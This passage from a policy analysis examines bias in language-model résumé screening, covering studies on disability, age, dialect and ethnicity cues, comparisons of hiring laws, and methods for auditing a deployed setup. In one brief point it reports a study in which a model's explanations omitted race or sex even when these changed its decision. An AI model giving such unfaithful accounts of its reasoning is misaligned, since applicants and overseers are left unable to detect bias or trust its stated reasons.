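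This design probably exaggerates the effect. The candidates differed in only one line and the model could not declare a tie, so even a slight preference could decide nearly every trial. Chen and Xiao (2026) show in *Beyond the Name* that a forced choice can mislead. They had nine models compare résumés with different cues to ethnic background. When the models had to pick one, a comparison with Anglo résumés produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which would normally suggest severe bias. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so in at least 94% of pairs, and the apparent disparity vanished. Kamruzzaman and Kim's result is still a good reason to keep answers to disability questions away from the model, because the models they tested could put an applicant at a disadvantage even for declining to answer.

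The largest and most informative experiment avoids part of this problem because its candidates also differed in qualifications. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of American employment. They generated realistic résumés and added a block of text that stated each candidate's sex and race and whether they reported a disability. Each model chose between two candidates 70,800 times. They then used a regression to separate the effect of each attribute from the effects of education, experience and skills.

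Among the 20 models further trained to act as assistants, disabled candidates did 6% worse than otherwise identical candidates. Women did 13% better than men, and Black candidates did 8% better than white candidates. The disability effect was less consistent across models than the other two, and some models favored disabled candidates.

These figures show how little an ordinary bias audit might reveal even if it included disability. The regression coefficient for disability was −0.066, on a logarithmic scale, which gives a ratio of:

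e^(−0.066) ≈ 0.94

Between two otherwise identical candidates, the models would choose the disabled one about 48.4% of the time. The ratio of the two selection rates is about 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold, and an auditor would need roughly 3,600 people in each group to detect the difference reliably.

Human employers seem to do much worse. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of field experiments in several countries, which found that applicants who disclosed a disability received 41% fewer positive responses. An American experiment found 26% fewer. The comparison with the models is rough, because the employers could reject everyone while the models had to choose somebody. Still, an employer that went back to manual screening because of a 6% penalty could easily make things worse for disabled applicants.

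The researchers also compared ten of the assistant models with their versions from before the later training. The training made the models far more responsive to qualifications, but it also more than doubled the disability penalty. One possible reason is that the training examples covered disability less. In the safety data for Olmo 3, a model with public training data, examples advocating equality for disabled people were 34% less common than those for gender and 40% less common than those for race. This gap fits the results, but the researchers did not test the explanation by retraining a model on different data.

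The study treats disability as a yes-or-no label, so it can't show whether the models treat a blind candidate differently from one with depression. It also measures only how the models respond to that label, so it would miss a model that ignores the label but rejects someone whose speech was garbled in transcription.

Selection rates also don't measure the harm in what a model writes about a candidate. In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six models generate 2,820 hiring scenarios and checked the text for patterns such as tokenism and praise of disabled people as inspirational. Some of these harms increased sharply when the disabled candidate also belonged to a marginalized gender or caste. Such text may influence a recruiter who reads it, even if the model recommends the candidate.

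### Employment gaps, speech and writing style

An applicant's disability can affect an application without being mentioned in it. For example, illness may leave a gap in a person's work history, as can pregnancy or caring for relatives. When asked about such gaps, all ten models in *BiasLab* leaned towards agreeing that candidates with a gap perform as well as others. GPT-5.2 agreed most strongly and DeepSeek V3.2 least.

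But a stated opinion is weak evidence of how a model would rate a résumé. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the later training introduced a further penalty of about 7% for disabled candidates whose résumés showed no work experience, and similar penalties for women and Black candidates. Having no work experience is more extreme than having a gap in it. To test how its own model treats gaps, an employer could compare the model's ratings of résumés that are identical except for a gap.

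Speech adds another source of error, because a transcript may not match what the applicant said. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) found that errors in automatic subtitles led viewers to rate both the speaker and the content of a talk lower. The speaker's accent had no effect of its own, although one of the accents used an AI-generated voice, which may have weakened the test. The viewers could also hear the speaker. A language model that receives only the transcript can't check it against the audio, so errors might matter more. Applicants whose speech the software recognizes poorly would be the most affected.

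Some employers may also try to filter out applications written by AI. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) found that a detector wrongly flagged text by probably autistic Reddit users more often than text by Reddit users in general. The probably autistic users' text was about as predictable as the rest, or slightly less so, so the usual explanation for such errors, that the flagged writing is more predictable, doesn't seem to explain the difference. The researchers could not be sure who in the general group was autistic, and casual posts differ from cover letters. The result is a reason to test a detector before using it on applicants, but it doesn't establish an error rate for hiring.

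In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) rewrote and reformatted résumés while checking that the evidence of competence stayed the same. Even models that were good at identifying stronger candidates could reverse their decisions when only the presentation changed. The study did not examine disability, but if a condition affects how someone writes or lays out a document, this instability could put them at a disadvantage even if the model infers nothing about their health.

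### Age and dialect

A résumé can easily signal age without stating it. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, gave ten open models a job vacancy and two candidates, and changed one candidate's name and graduation year. The year implied an age either below 35 or above 45. Each model made 121,600 choices across 76 occupations, and the researchers repeated the test on versions of the models that had not received the later training.

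The trained versions were 3.6% less likely than the untrained ones to call back older applicants, and the shift occurred in eight of the ten models. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected also rose, from 5.6% to 17.3%. Much of this increase came from better agreement about who had the right skills, which is partly good. But the share consistently rejected ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, and age accounted for most of the difference.

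The test may not isolate age. If only the graduation year changes, the older candidate has had more time to build a career but shows no more experience, and a model might be reacting to that instead. Bone and colleagues' result still fits with Claude 2.0's lower approval of people over 60 in the earlier test at Anthropic. The claims that have advanced furthest in *Mobley v. Workday* also concern age, which New York's audit would not have measured.

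Dialect is harder to tabulate because application forms don't record it. Lukk cites experiments that showed negative associations with African American dialect. Most applicants write their résumés in standard English, so these associations are probably a greater risk in interview transcripts and chat-based screening. To detect the problem, an auditor would need pairs of answers with the same content in two dialects.

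### What models infer from free text

Unlike a scorer with a fixed list of features, a language model reads everything in a résumé, including hobbies and volunteer work. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such details in Singapore, using 100 neutral résumés and 4,000 variants without names. Each variant included languages, activities and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnicities and one of two genders. The models identified both attributes accurately. Languages alone revealed ethnicity, while hobbies and activities helped reveal gender. The models' decisions favored résumés with markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men.

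An employer could respond by deleting the languages, but Chen and Xiao show in *Beyond the Name* that this would not hide an applicant's background. They wrote 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney that listed only English and differed only in a short section on community work, activities and interests. Models identified the intended background (Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese) 76% of the time on average. They were always right with explicit cues, and right 9% to 69% of the time with the faintest cues.

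Yet the cues barely affected the scores. Any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. This seems to conflict with the Singapore study, but the two studies used different résumés and cues. Chen and Xiao also had little chance of finding an effect on shortlisting, because all their candidates met every mandatory requirement and most models shortlisted everyone. Borderline candidates might have produced a different result. So far, there is good evidence that models can infer ethnic background from free text, but mixed evidence on whether this affects their output.

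The same reasoning applies to attributes that New York's list omits. A résumé might mention volunteering at a mosque, leading an LGBTQ student group or taking maternity leave. If a model gave such applicants lower scores, the required audit would show it only if the effect also differed by sex or race.

### Other ways to test

A correspondence test is the cheapest way to find out how a model reacts to these cues. The auditor can state a disability outright or imply it through an award, a résumé gap or a request for extra time, and can test dozens of conditions that are too rare to study in real applicant data. The experiments suggest that the test should allow ties where the real process does, include borderline candidates, and compare a disability-related award with an equally impressive award of another kind. The method also works for religion, sexual orientation and pregnancy. It can't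 detect an inaccessible form or an interview format that prevents someone from showing what they can do, because no disabled person takes part.

To learn whether the process works for disabled applicants, the employer needs disabled people to try it. Participants who are blind, deaf, dyslexic or autistic could submit applications and complete the interview with their usual assistive technology, and an experienced recruiter could assess the same answers independently. If the model rates a deaf participant's answers as incoherent and the recruiter finds them excellent, the employer has found a problem to fix without needing a large sample. But twenty successful participants would not prove that the process works for everyone, because disabilities vary so much. The employer would also have to repeat at least part of the test after a major change to the format.

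An accessibility review covers some of the same ground for less money. A specialist checks whether an applicant can complete each step with a screen reader or without a mouse, whether videos have captions and whether time limits are adjustable. This can find barriers that stop people before the model receives anything, so they never appear among the rejected applicants. It reveals nothing about how the model judges the answers. (Gerchick and colleagues recommend accessibility standards for the published audits too, so that people who use assistive technology can read them.)

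Accommodation logs record which real applicants asked for a change, how long the employer took to respond, what it offered and whether the person advanced. If an employer usually takes three weeks to answer but its interview link expires after one, the log will show the problem. The log won't include people like the participant who described a disability-related need as a scheduling issue. An employer with no requests may have an accessible process, or applicants who are afraid to ask. The log contains sensitive information, so recruiters and the screening model should not have access to it.

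### Collecting or inferring sensitive attributes

To calculate a ratio for disability, religion or sexual orientation, an auditor needs to know who belongs to each group. The employer can ask applicants, or someone can guess.

Asking people about disability is more accurate, but the ADA generally bars employers from asking before they make a job offer, though it allows some voluntary surveys linked to affirmative action. Such a survey would still miss people who don't trust the employer with the answer. More of them might respond if an independent body held the answers and gave the auditor only totals, though it's uncertain how many.

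Guessing would avoid the low response rate, and the free-text experiments suggest that a language model could often guess ethnic background. New York forbids inferred data in its audits. For disability, the errors alone are a good reason to keep that ban. Suppose 500 of 10,000 applicants are disabled, and 30% of them pass, compared with 50% of the others. The true ratio is 0.60. Software that infers disability correctly flags 80% of the disabled applicants and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

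- flagged as disabled: 400 disabled and 950 other applicants, of whom 595 pass (44.1%)
- not flagged: 100 disabled and 8,550 other applicants, of whom 4,305 pass (49.8%)
- measured ratio: 44.1 ÷ 49.8 = 0.89

The audit would report a severe gap as a mild one, because most of the people flagged as disabled are not. The employer would also hold a list of 1,350 people whom software had labelled disabled, including 400 disabled people who may have chosen not to tell anyone. Inferring age is easier to defend, because an auditor can often estimate it from a graduation year and report it in broad bands. An employer would learn more from having a few dozen disabled volunteers try the process than from guessing which of thousands of applicants are disabled.

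## What do other laws require, and is the legal basis of the impact ratio secure?

Outside New York City, most employers that screen applicants with a language model are subject to laws that do not require an impact ratio. Some of these laws require notices and explanations, others make employers liable for discriminatory results, and the European Union regulates the screening software much like a product with safety risks. The legal basis of New York's audit is also weaker than it was in 2021, because the federal government is withdrawing the texts that the audit's categories and calculations came from.

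### Colorado: explanations instead of assessments

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on AI in important decisions, including hiring, lending and insurance. It would have required companies using such systems to take reasonable care against discrimination and complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial change. The 90-day deadline would have suited language models. A retailer whose vendor switched to a new model in March would probably have needed a new assessment by the summer, whereas New York's rule arguably lets the retailer wait until the following January.

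The governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. From January 2027, it drops the impact assessments and relies on notice, explanation and human review. An employer could meet all these duties without comparing results between groups.

The new approach can help individuals in ways a ratio can't. For example, an explanation might show that the model misread an applicant's work history. But it would rarely reveal bias, because each applicant sees only their own result and the stated reasons may leave out what mattered. In Karvonen and Marks's test, a model's explanations never mentioned race or sex, even when these had changed its decision. Human review can also miss bias if the reviewer sees the model's recommendation first. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants mostly followed even biased recommendations.

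### California and Illinois: liability for the result

California's employment rules on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, don't require an audit either. They apply the state's ban on discrimination to any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. They therefore cover uses that New York's tests of reliance leave out, such as a model's score that counts as much as an interview. They also cover disability, age, religion and the other attributes that California law protects.

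Under these rules, if a rejected applicant sues, a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good, recent and broad the tests were, what they found, and how the employer responded. For a prompted model, these are better questions than whether an audit is less than a year old, because a test from January would count for less if the employer had rewritten its criteria in June. A vendor's pooled figures would also count for less if the employer's criteria were unusual. The rules also require employers to keep data from these systems for four years, including data used to customize a system for them, which arguably covers the prompt.

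The weakness of California's approach is that nobody has to review an employer's tests until somebody sues. Applicants seldom know enough to sue, and California doesn't require employers to publish their tests. An employer that tests thoroughly may find a problem that a plaintiff can later use against it, although a court would also weigh how the employer responded.

California's privacy rules add separate duties from January 2027 for businesses large enough to fall under the state's privacy law. They apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement exempts a system only if the person knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Coverage in New York depends on how much weight the output has, which employers may not know. California's test is easier to check, because an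 inspector can find out whether the recruiter opened the résumé.

Covered businesses must tell people about the system in advance and, on request, explain how it was used in their case. They must usually let people opt out. An employer that uses the system only to assess whether applicants can do the job doesn't have to offer an opt-out if the system works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer can hardly know whether its system meets those conditions without testing its own configuration, so the exception indirectly gives employers a reason to test.

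Illinois has the simplest rule. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in recruitment, hiring or promotion. Employers also may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, and they must give notice when they use AI for these purposes. The definition of AI includes generative AI, so the law covers an employer that pastes résumés into a chatbot, and New York's question about whether a prompted model identifies what matters doesn't arise. The law doesn't specify how to measure a discriminatory effect, so selection rates would probably be the first evidence in a lawsuit.

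### Colorado's rules for insurers

Colorado still requires quantitative testing in one industry, insurance. A 2021 state law bars insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate, and requires them to test for this. In September 2023, the state's insurance division published a draft testing rule for life insurance that differs from New York's audit in almost every important respect.

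Under the draft, an insurer would estimate applicants' race and ethnicity from their first names, surnames and addresses, which New York forbids auditors to do. The estimates are sometimes wrong for individuals, but life insurers don't usually ask applicants about race, so without estimates they would have no racial data to test. The insurer would then check for a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approvals. If it approved 90% of white applicants and 85% of Black applicants, the gap would reach five points, even though the impact ratio would be 0.94. If the insurer found a significant gap of that size, it would run further tests to find out which data caused it.

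The second stage, which requires the insurer to look for a cause, is the draft's main advantage over a table of ratios. This stage would be harder to apply to a language model that reads a whole file. An insurer can remove one variable from a statistical formula and recalculate the prices, but a language model may infer the same fact from several parts of the text. The insurer could instead delete or change one kind of information in each file and run the model again.

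### The European Union: the employer as provider

The EU's AI Act classes software for filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. Most of the resulting duties fall on the "provider", normally the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. A company that only uses the system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform workers and applicants.

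An employer that adapts a general-purpose model can become the provider itself. Under Article 25, this happens when a company changes the intended purpose of a system, expressly including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. If a developer sells a chatbot for office work and an employer prompts it to rank applicants, the employer has arguably changed its purpose. An employer that builds its own screening tool on a commercial model has an even weaker case that it is not the provider, because it has developed the tool for its own use.

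As the provider, the employer would need to manage risks, write technical documentation, design human oversight, test the system's accuracy and assess whether it complies with the Act. Providers of hiring systems normally make this assessment themselves, without an outside auditor. The employer would also have to examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination. If it has only prompted a model, not trained one, this duty covers the data it uses for testing. The Act sets no ratio and no list of groups to compare, so two employers could test in very different ways.

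The employer may also lack the information it needs. The original developer normally has to cooperate with the new provider and hand over technical documents, but it can withhold the documents if it clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a warning has a provider's duties but knows very little about how the model was made.

The Act also covers some uses that New York's law misses. It exempts some preparatory tasks from the high-risk rules, but not when a system profiles people, which includes evaluating their performance at work. A written summary that describes a candidate as reliable could therefore count as high-risk even without a score. Rewriting a prompt might also require a new assessment if the change affects compliance and the original assessment didn't anticipate it. Basing reassessment on such changes is better than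 basing it on a date, though a recruiter may not recognize that an ordinary edit qualifies.

None of this applies to hiring yet. The EU has postponed the duties for hiring systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

| Law | Applies from | Main duties of an employer that writes its own prompt | Must it calculate rates by group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | July 2023 | Independent audit, published summary, notice | Yes, by sex, race and ethnicity |
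| California employment rules | October 2025 | Avoid discriminatory results, keep records | No, but testing counts as evidence |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | January 2026 | Avoid discriminatory effects, give notice | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | January 2027 | Notice, explanation, human review | No |
| California privacy rules | January 2027 | Notice, access and usually an opt-out, if no person is properly involved | No |
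| EU AI Act | December 2027 | Probably the duties of a provider, including checks for bias | No fixed measure |

Of the laws in the table, New York's covers the narrowest range of uses, but it is the only one that requires employers to publish results. Applicants under the other laws may get more information about their own rejection but have no way to compare it with anyone else's.

### The federal texts behind New York's audit

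Local Law 144 takes its list of groups from the EEO-1, the federal workforce report. Companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, have had to file the form every year since 1966 (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). They report the number of workers by sex, race and ethnicity in ten broad job categories.

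On July 21, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the report, and the public could comment until August 24. The law firm Seyfarth explains that employers must keep reporting until the agency adopts a final rule. The agency seems not to have adopted one as of early December 2026.

The impact ratio comes from the 1978 guidelines on employee selection, and the federal government has gone further in dismantling these. Two of the four bodies that adopted them have already acted. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), successor to the Civil Service Commission, removed references to the guidelines from its federal hiring rules on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Labor Department then rescinded its own copy, effective October 26, as part of a wider repeal of federal contractor rules described in Crowell & Moring's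 *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework*.

The EEOC's version matters most to private employers, and it still appears to be in force. An agency agenda reported by the National Law Review projected a final rule rescinding it in November 2026, effective in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the rescission had gone to the White House for review, usually one of the last steps before publication. As with the EEO-1, no final rule seems to have appeared by early December.

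The last step could come with little warning. In June the EEOC rescinded related guidelines on voluntary affirmative action without asking for public comment. It could do this because it classified the change as a final interpretive rule, according to the employers' association DirectEmployers (2026). The agency's agenda uses similar terms to describe the part of the 1978 guidelines it wants to rescind.

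### The Justice Department's opinion

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the executive branch on the law, set out the legal argument behind these changes in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), dated June 9. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal ban on job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, had asked whether the rules on disparate impact were constitutional as her agency applied them.

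The Office of Legal Counsel answered that they were not. In its view, the Constitution guarantees equal treatment and not equal results, and an employer that can be liable for unequal results alone will start to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. The government may not pressure private companies into doing what it may not do itself. The opinion does not strike down disparate-impact claims altogether, but accepts them as a way to expose practices that are likely to hide intentional discrimination. It sets three conditions:

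- The employer's defense should be easy to meet. A practice has to be a reasonable way to pursue a valid business aim, and only irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job should lead to liability.
- The person suing has to prove that the specific practice caused the gap, and not some outside factor or another of the employer's practices.
- That person also has to identify an alternative that would serve the employer equally well and have less disparate impact.

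Suppose a prompted model passes 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.60. Under the 1978 guidelines, the employer would normally need a validation study to justify the model. The Office of Legal Counsel objects to how demanding such studies are. By its count, the guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a study that compares test scores with job performance. Under the office's reading of Title VII, the employer could probably defend the model by explaining why its criteria made sense for the job.

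That would remove much of the pressure on employers to check whether a prompted model works. Some of the models Castleman and colleagues tested often failed to pick the stronger of two candidates, but a company could still call such a model a plausible way to sort applications. The opinion presumes that aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks are job-related, but it doesn't discuss AI, so it's unclear whether the same presumption would apply to a recruiter's prompt.

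The condition on causes would make pooled audits even less useful in court. A ratio that combines several jobs, prompts and model versions can't show which of them produced the gap. A plaintiff would need the records for one configuration and preferably a second run with one element changed.

The condition on alternatives, though, may be easier to meet for a language model than for an older test. Designing a new written exam is slow and expensive, and the applicants who took the old one are no longer available to take it. With a language model, an expert could delete "polished written English" from the prompt and run the same applications again. If the impact ratio rose from 0.60 to 0.85 and the model still identified the strongest candidates, the plaintiff would have an alternative that cost the employer almost nothing. This works only if the employer kept the applications, the model is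 still available, and a court gives the plaintiff access to the records. In the lawsuit against Workday, a judge refused the plaintiffs' request for customers' applicant data.

### What the opinion can't change

An opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel normally binds federal agencies, but it doesn't bind courts and can't amend a statute. The Supreme Court recognized disparate-impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. These requirements excluded more Black workers and had no significant relation to job performance. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

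Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into Title VII in 1991. A plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If it does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative with less impact. Congress put the burden of the second step on the employer in order to reverse part of a 1989 Supreme Court decision.

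So courts apply the same law to private lawsuits as they did before June, but the EEOC is much less likely to help people who sue. DCI Consulting's *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan* indicates that the agency's new priorities leave out disparate impact, while Title VII is unchanged.

The Office of Legal Counsel also limits its conclusions. It doesn't question using statistics as one piece of evidence that an employer discriminated on purpose. It leaves aside age discrimination, which falls under a separate statute, so its opinion doesn't cover the age claims that have advanced furthest against Workday. The opinion never mentions the four-fifths rule.

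Precedent supports some parts of its argument more than others. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing case, the Supreme Court warned that liability based only on a statistical gap would raise serious constitutional questions, and it required a clear causal link. Its claim that only irrational or arbitrary practices can be unlawful, which no court has to accept, is harder to reconcile with the 1991 text, since an employer can have a rational reason for a practice that is far from necessary.

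The greater risk to the impact ratio is that the Supreme Court could restrict disparate-impact law. In 2009 Justice Antonin Scalia predicted that the Court would eventually have to decide whether that law is compatible with equal protection. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Court narrowed a similar rule in voting law so that it applies only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel relies heavily on that case. If the Court applied the same reasoning to employment, a low ratio would be only one piece of evidence of intent, and an employer could usually rebut it with a plausible explanation.

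### What happens to Local Law 144

Rescinding the 1978 guidelines would have little direct effect on New York's audit. The city's rule defines how to calculate the ratio, so auditors don't need the federal text, and the rule never adopted the 0.80 threshold. But readers would lose the official benchmark they use to interpret the results. Under the guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a ratio of 0.72 as evidence of adverse impact. After a rescission, many lawyers and statisticians would still consider that ratio low, but without an official standard behind them.

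Ending the EEO-1 would cause a more basic problem. Local Law 144 requires auditors to test for disparate impact on the categories that are "required to be reported" by employers to the EEOC under a specific federal regulation. If the agency removes that regulation, employers won't have to report any categories under it, and someone could argue that Local Law 144 no longer requires a test for any group.

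That argument would probably fail. Courts often read a law's reference to a specific provision as meaning the provision's wording when the law was adopted, so the 2021 categories would still apply. The other reading would leave the audits with no categories to compare, which the Council can't have intended. But the argument isn't frivolous, because the law refers to a continuing duty to report, and the federal categories have changed before. According to the EEOC's (2026) proposal, the first form counted only four minority groups, and the category for people of two or more races dates from a notice in 2005. The Council may have wanted New York's audits to follow such changes. It could remove the doubt by listing the categories in the law, and it could add age at the same time.

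A shortage of data would be harder to fix. Auditors in New York aren't allowed to guess an applicant's race or sex, so they depend on employers to ask. Employers' reason to ask comes mainly from the record-keeping part of the 1978 guidelines, so ending the EEO-1, which counts employees rather than applicants, wouldn't directly remove it. On June 24, 2026, the federal government renewed its approval for collecting those records for another three years. DirectEmployers (2026) stresses in its summary of the renewal that the duty to keep them is separate from the EEO-1 and remains fully in effect.

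The EEOC may drop the guidelines' record-keeping rules, since its agenda includes a second proposal on them, according to the National Law Review. If it does, some employers will stop asking applicants about race and sex, while others will continue because of state laws. California's pay reports and a new workforce report in Massachusetts build on the federal categories, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis, though these reports cover employees rather than applicants. Local Law 144 doesn't itself order employers to collect the information. Most of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected already had candidates whose race or sex was unknown, and an employer could comply with the law even if that group grew so large that the ratios meant very little.

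A New York City applicant could still use an impact ratio in court even if federal disparate-impact law changes, because the city's Human Rights Law recognizes disparate-impact claims separately from Title VII. The opinion doesn't address the city law.

### Do ratios push employers to decide by race?

The Office of Legal Counsel illustrates its main claim with *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, used an exam to choose firefighters for promotion, and white candidates did better than others. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and threw out the results, so the firefighters who had earned a promotion didn't get one. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit.

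This case shows that an employer can react to a statistical gap by treating people differently because of race, but it also shows that the law already forbids that reaction unless the employer has strong evidence. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that employers have an incentive to react this way even when they would win in court, because they fear being sued. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how often employers behave this way, and the opinion supports it with court cases and legal scholarship, not data.

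The objection applies to audits as well as lawsuits. According to the opinion, an employer can't know whether a practice has an adverse impact until it has studied the results by group, which brings race into the evaluation of almost every practice. The opinion also calls categories such as "Asian" and "Hispanic" overbroad and arbitrary. New York requires this kind of study, with those categories, and requires the employer to publish it.

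The EEOC (2026) makes a similar case against its own form. It has preliminarily concluded that a general duty to classify workers by race, without any allegation against the employer, may violate the Constitution, and that the reports may encourage discrimination against people not considered minorities. It would still ask a particular employer for demographic records when investigating a complaint. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that Lucas said at the hearing that the requirement "may promote racial stereotyping at work".

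Former Democratic commissioners and civil rights groups answer that the agency is giving up an essential way to find patterns of discrimination. Olson and Savage note that the EEOC has used the reports to set its enforcement priorities and inform some investigations. Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only remaining Democrat, voted against the proposal and argued that it would cripple the agency's ability to protect workers. According to Seyfarth, she listed what depends on demographic data, including validation studies, investigations, employers' checks on themselves and new state requirements. Lucas cited the June opinion in response.

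Their reply is especially strong for language models. A rejected applicant sees one decision and perhaps a sensible explanation of it. If a model marks down everyone who attended certain colleges, only a comparison across many applicants will show that the rule excludes one group more than another. People with reason to complain therefore don't know it, and an investigator who waits for a specific allegation before asking for data may wait a long time.

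But the worry about race-based reactions is also stronger for language models than for older tools. To change a trained scorer, a company would usually have to retrain it, and several people would know. With a language model, a recruiter embarrassed by a ratio of 0.70 can add "make sure the shortlist is diverse" to the prompt in seconds. If the model responds by favoring applicants with Black-associated names, the employer is treating people differently because of race. The next audit would show a better ratio, and only a correspondence test would reveal why.

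An employer can lawfully respond to a low ratio by removing criteria that don't matter for the job or by advertising more widely. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court accepted that an employer may consider fairness to all groups while designing a test, before anyone takes it. But Congress expressly banned adding points for one race or using different cut-offs by race in 1991. An employer can therefore probably remove an irrelevant demand for "cultural fit" from a prompt for future applicants, but probably can't tell the model to balance the shortlist by race.

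The best answer to the objection is probably to test for both problems rather than stop calculating the ratio. A ratio alone gives employers a number to improve and no check on how they improve it. Auditors who also swapped the names on applications would probably catch an employer that corrected its ratio by favoring one group. This would address much of the practical concern, but not the objection in principle that governments shouldn't make companies sort people by race at all.

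Courts have not generally accepted that principle for data collection. In *Caulfield v. Board of Education* (1978), a case about records of New York City teachers' race, the federal appeals court that covers New York held that collecting such data is not in itself unconstitutional. Its constitutionality depends on how the government uses the data. Local Law 144 requires no action on the results, which makes it easier to defend than a law that penalizes a low ratio.

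### Federal pressure on state AI laws

A separate federal effort targets state AI laws directly. An executive order President Trump signed in December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. The order criticized Colorado's 2024 act by name, arguing that a ban on "algorithmic discrimination" could force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results. Colorado replaced the act five months later.

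An executive order can't repeal a state law, so states can enforce theirs until a court or Congress intervenes. The order also refers to state laws, and New York's audit is required by a city law. But two of the order's arguments could reappear in a lawsuit against the city. The first is against laws that require models to change truthful output. It fits Local Law 144 poorly, because an employer may publish a bad ratio and keep using the same tool. The second is against laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. This is the more serious challenge, because the city's law consists largely of a forced disclosure. The city could answer that governments often require companies to publish plain facts about their products. That defense works best if the published numbers are accurate and give applicants useful information about the tool that screened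 them. This is hard to claim for a pooled ratio based on an earlier model and someone else's prompts.

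## What kind of audit would fit a prompted language model?

An audit can test whether a language model treats similar applications alike or whether it produces equal results across groups. A model can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose two employers each receive applications from 100 white and 100 Black candidates.

Employer A's model passes everyone who lists an unpaid internship, and 60 white and 30 Black candidates list one. At employer B, 50 white and 60 Black candidates meet the criteria, but the model rejects ten of the qualified Black candidates because of their names.

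| | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| White candidates who pass | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Black candidates who pass | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Impact ratio | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Rejected Black candidates who would pass under a white name | 0 | 10 |

An auditor would find nothing wrong at A by only swapping names, or at B by only calculating ratios. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) argues more generally that group ratios describe a population and can't explain a single decision, so it proposes testing individual decisions as well. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also recommend such tests, because equal ratios don't confirm that a model treats individuals without bias.

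### Correspondence tests on the deployed configuration

New York's law could require auditors to send matched applications through the employer's own setup, with the same model version, prompt, résumé format and cut-off. The auditor would need résumés and permission to run the setup, but not the race or sex of real applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran argue that a defensible version of such an audit needs several answer formats, a planted disparity, and a check that every group received equivalent applications.

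The answer format can determine whether a test detects differences between résumés. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, and the average score from one model, MiniMax-M3, fell from 72.0 to 59.5. When they asked the same model for a yes or no, it shortlisted both versions every time. A name test that used those yes-or-no answers would probably find no bias, because the model rejected nobody. The auditor has to test the format the employer uses, but should also include borderline candidates and have the model rate them on a finer scale.

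An audit of rankings has to account for the order in which candidates are listed. All four models in that study chose the stronger of two candidates more often when that candidate was listed second, and for Nemotron-3-Ultra the difference was 58%. Vohra and Ravikiran's models favored the candidate listed first. Because the direction varies, an auditor has to put each name group in each position equally often instead of subtracting a standard correction.

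Averages can also hide large differences for individuals. Roy and colleagues compared Indian surnames associated with protected castes and tribes with other surnames and found no overall effect. But GPT-OSS-120B scored one weakened résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction. With a cut-off of 70, the surname would have determined whether this candidate advanced. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) treats arbitrary differences, such as those caused by formatting, as relevant to fairness in themselves. An audit should therefore report how many outcomes change when the name does, as well as the average gap. It also has to run some applications twice under the same name, because a model's answers can vary even when the input stays the same.

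A planted disparity is a bias of known size that the auditor adds to find out whether the test would detect it. Vohra and Ravikiran's version checked only their statistics. A more demanding version would remove a required qualification from some résumés in one name group and see whether the test detected a gap. If the model's answers didn't change, the auditor would know the test wasn't sensitive enough.

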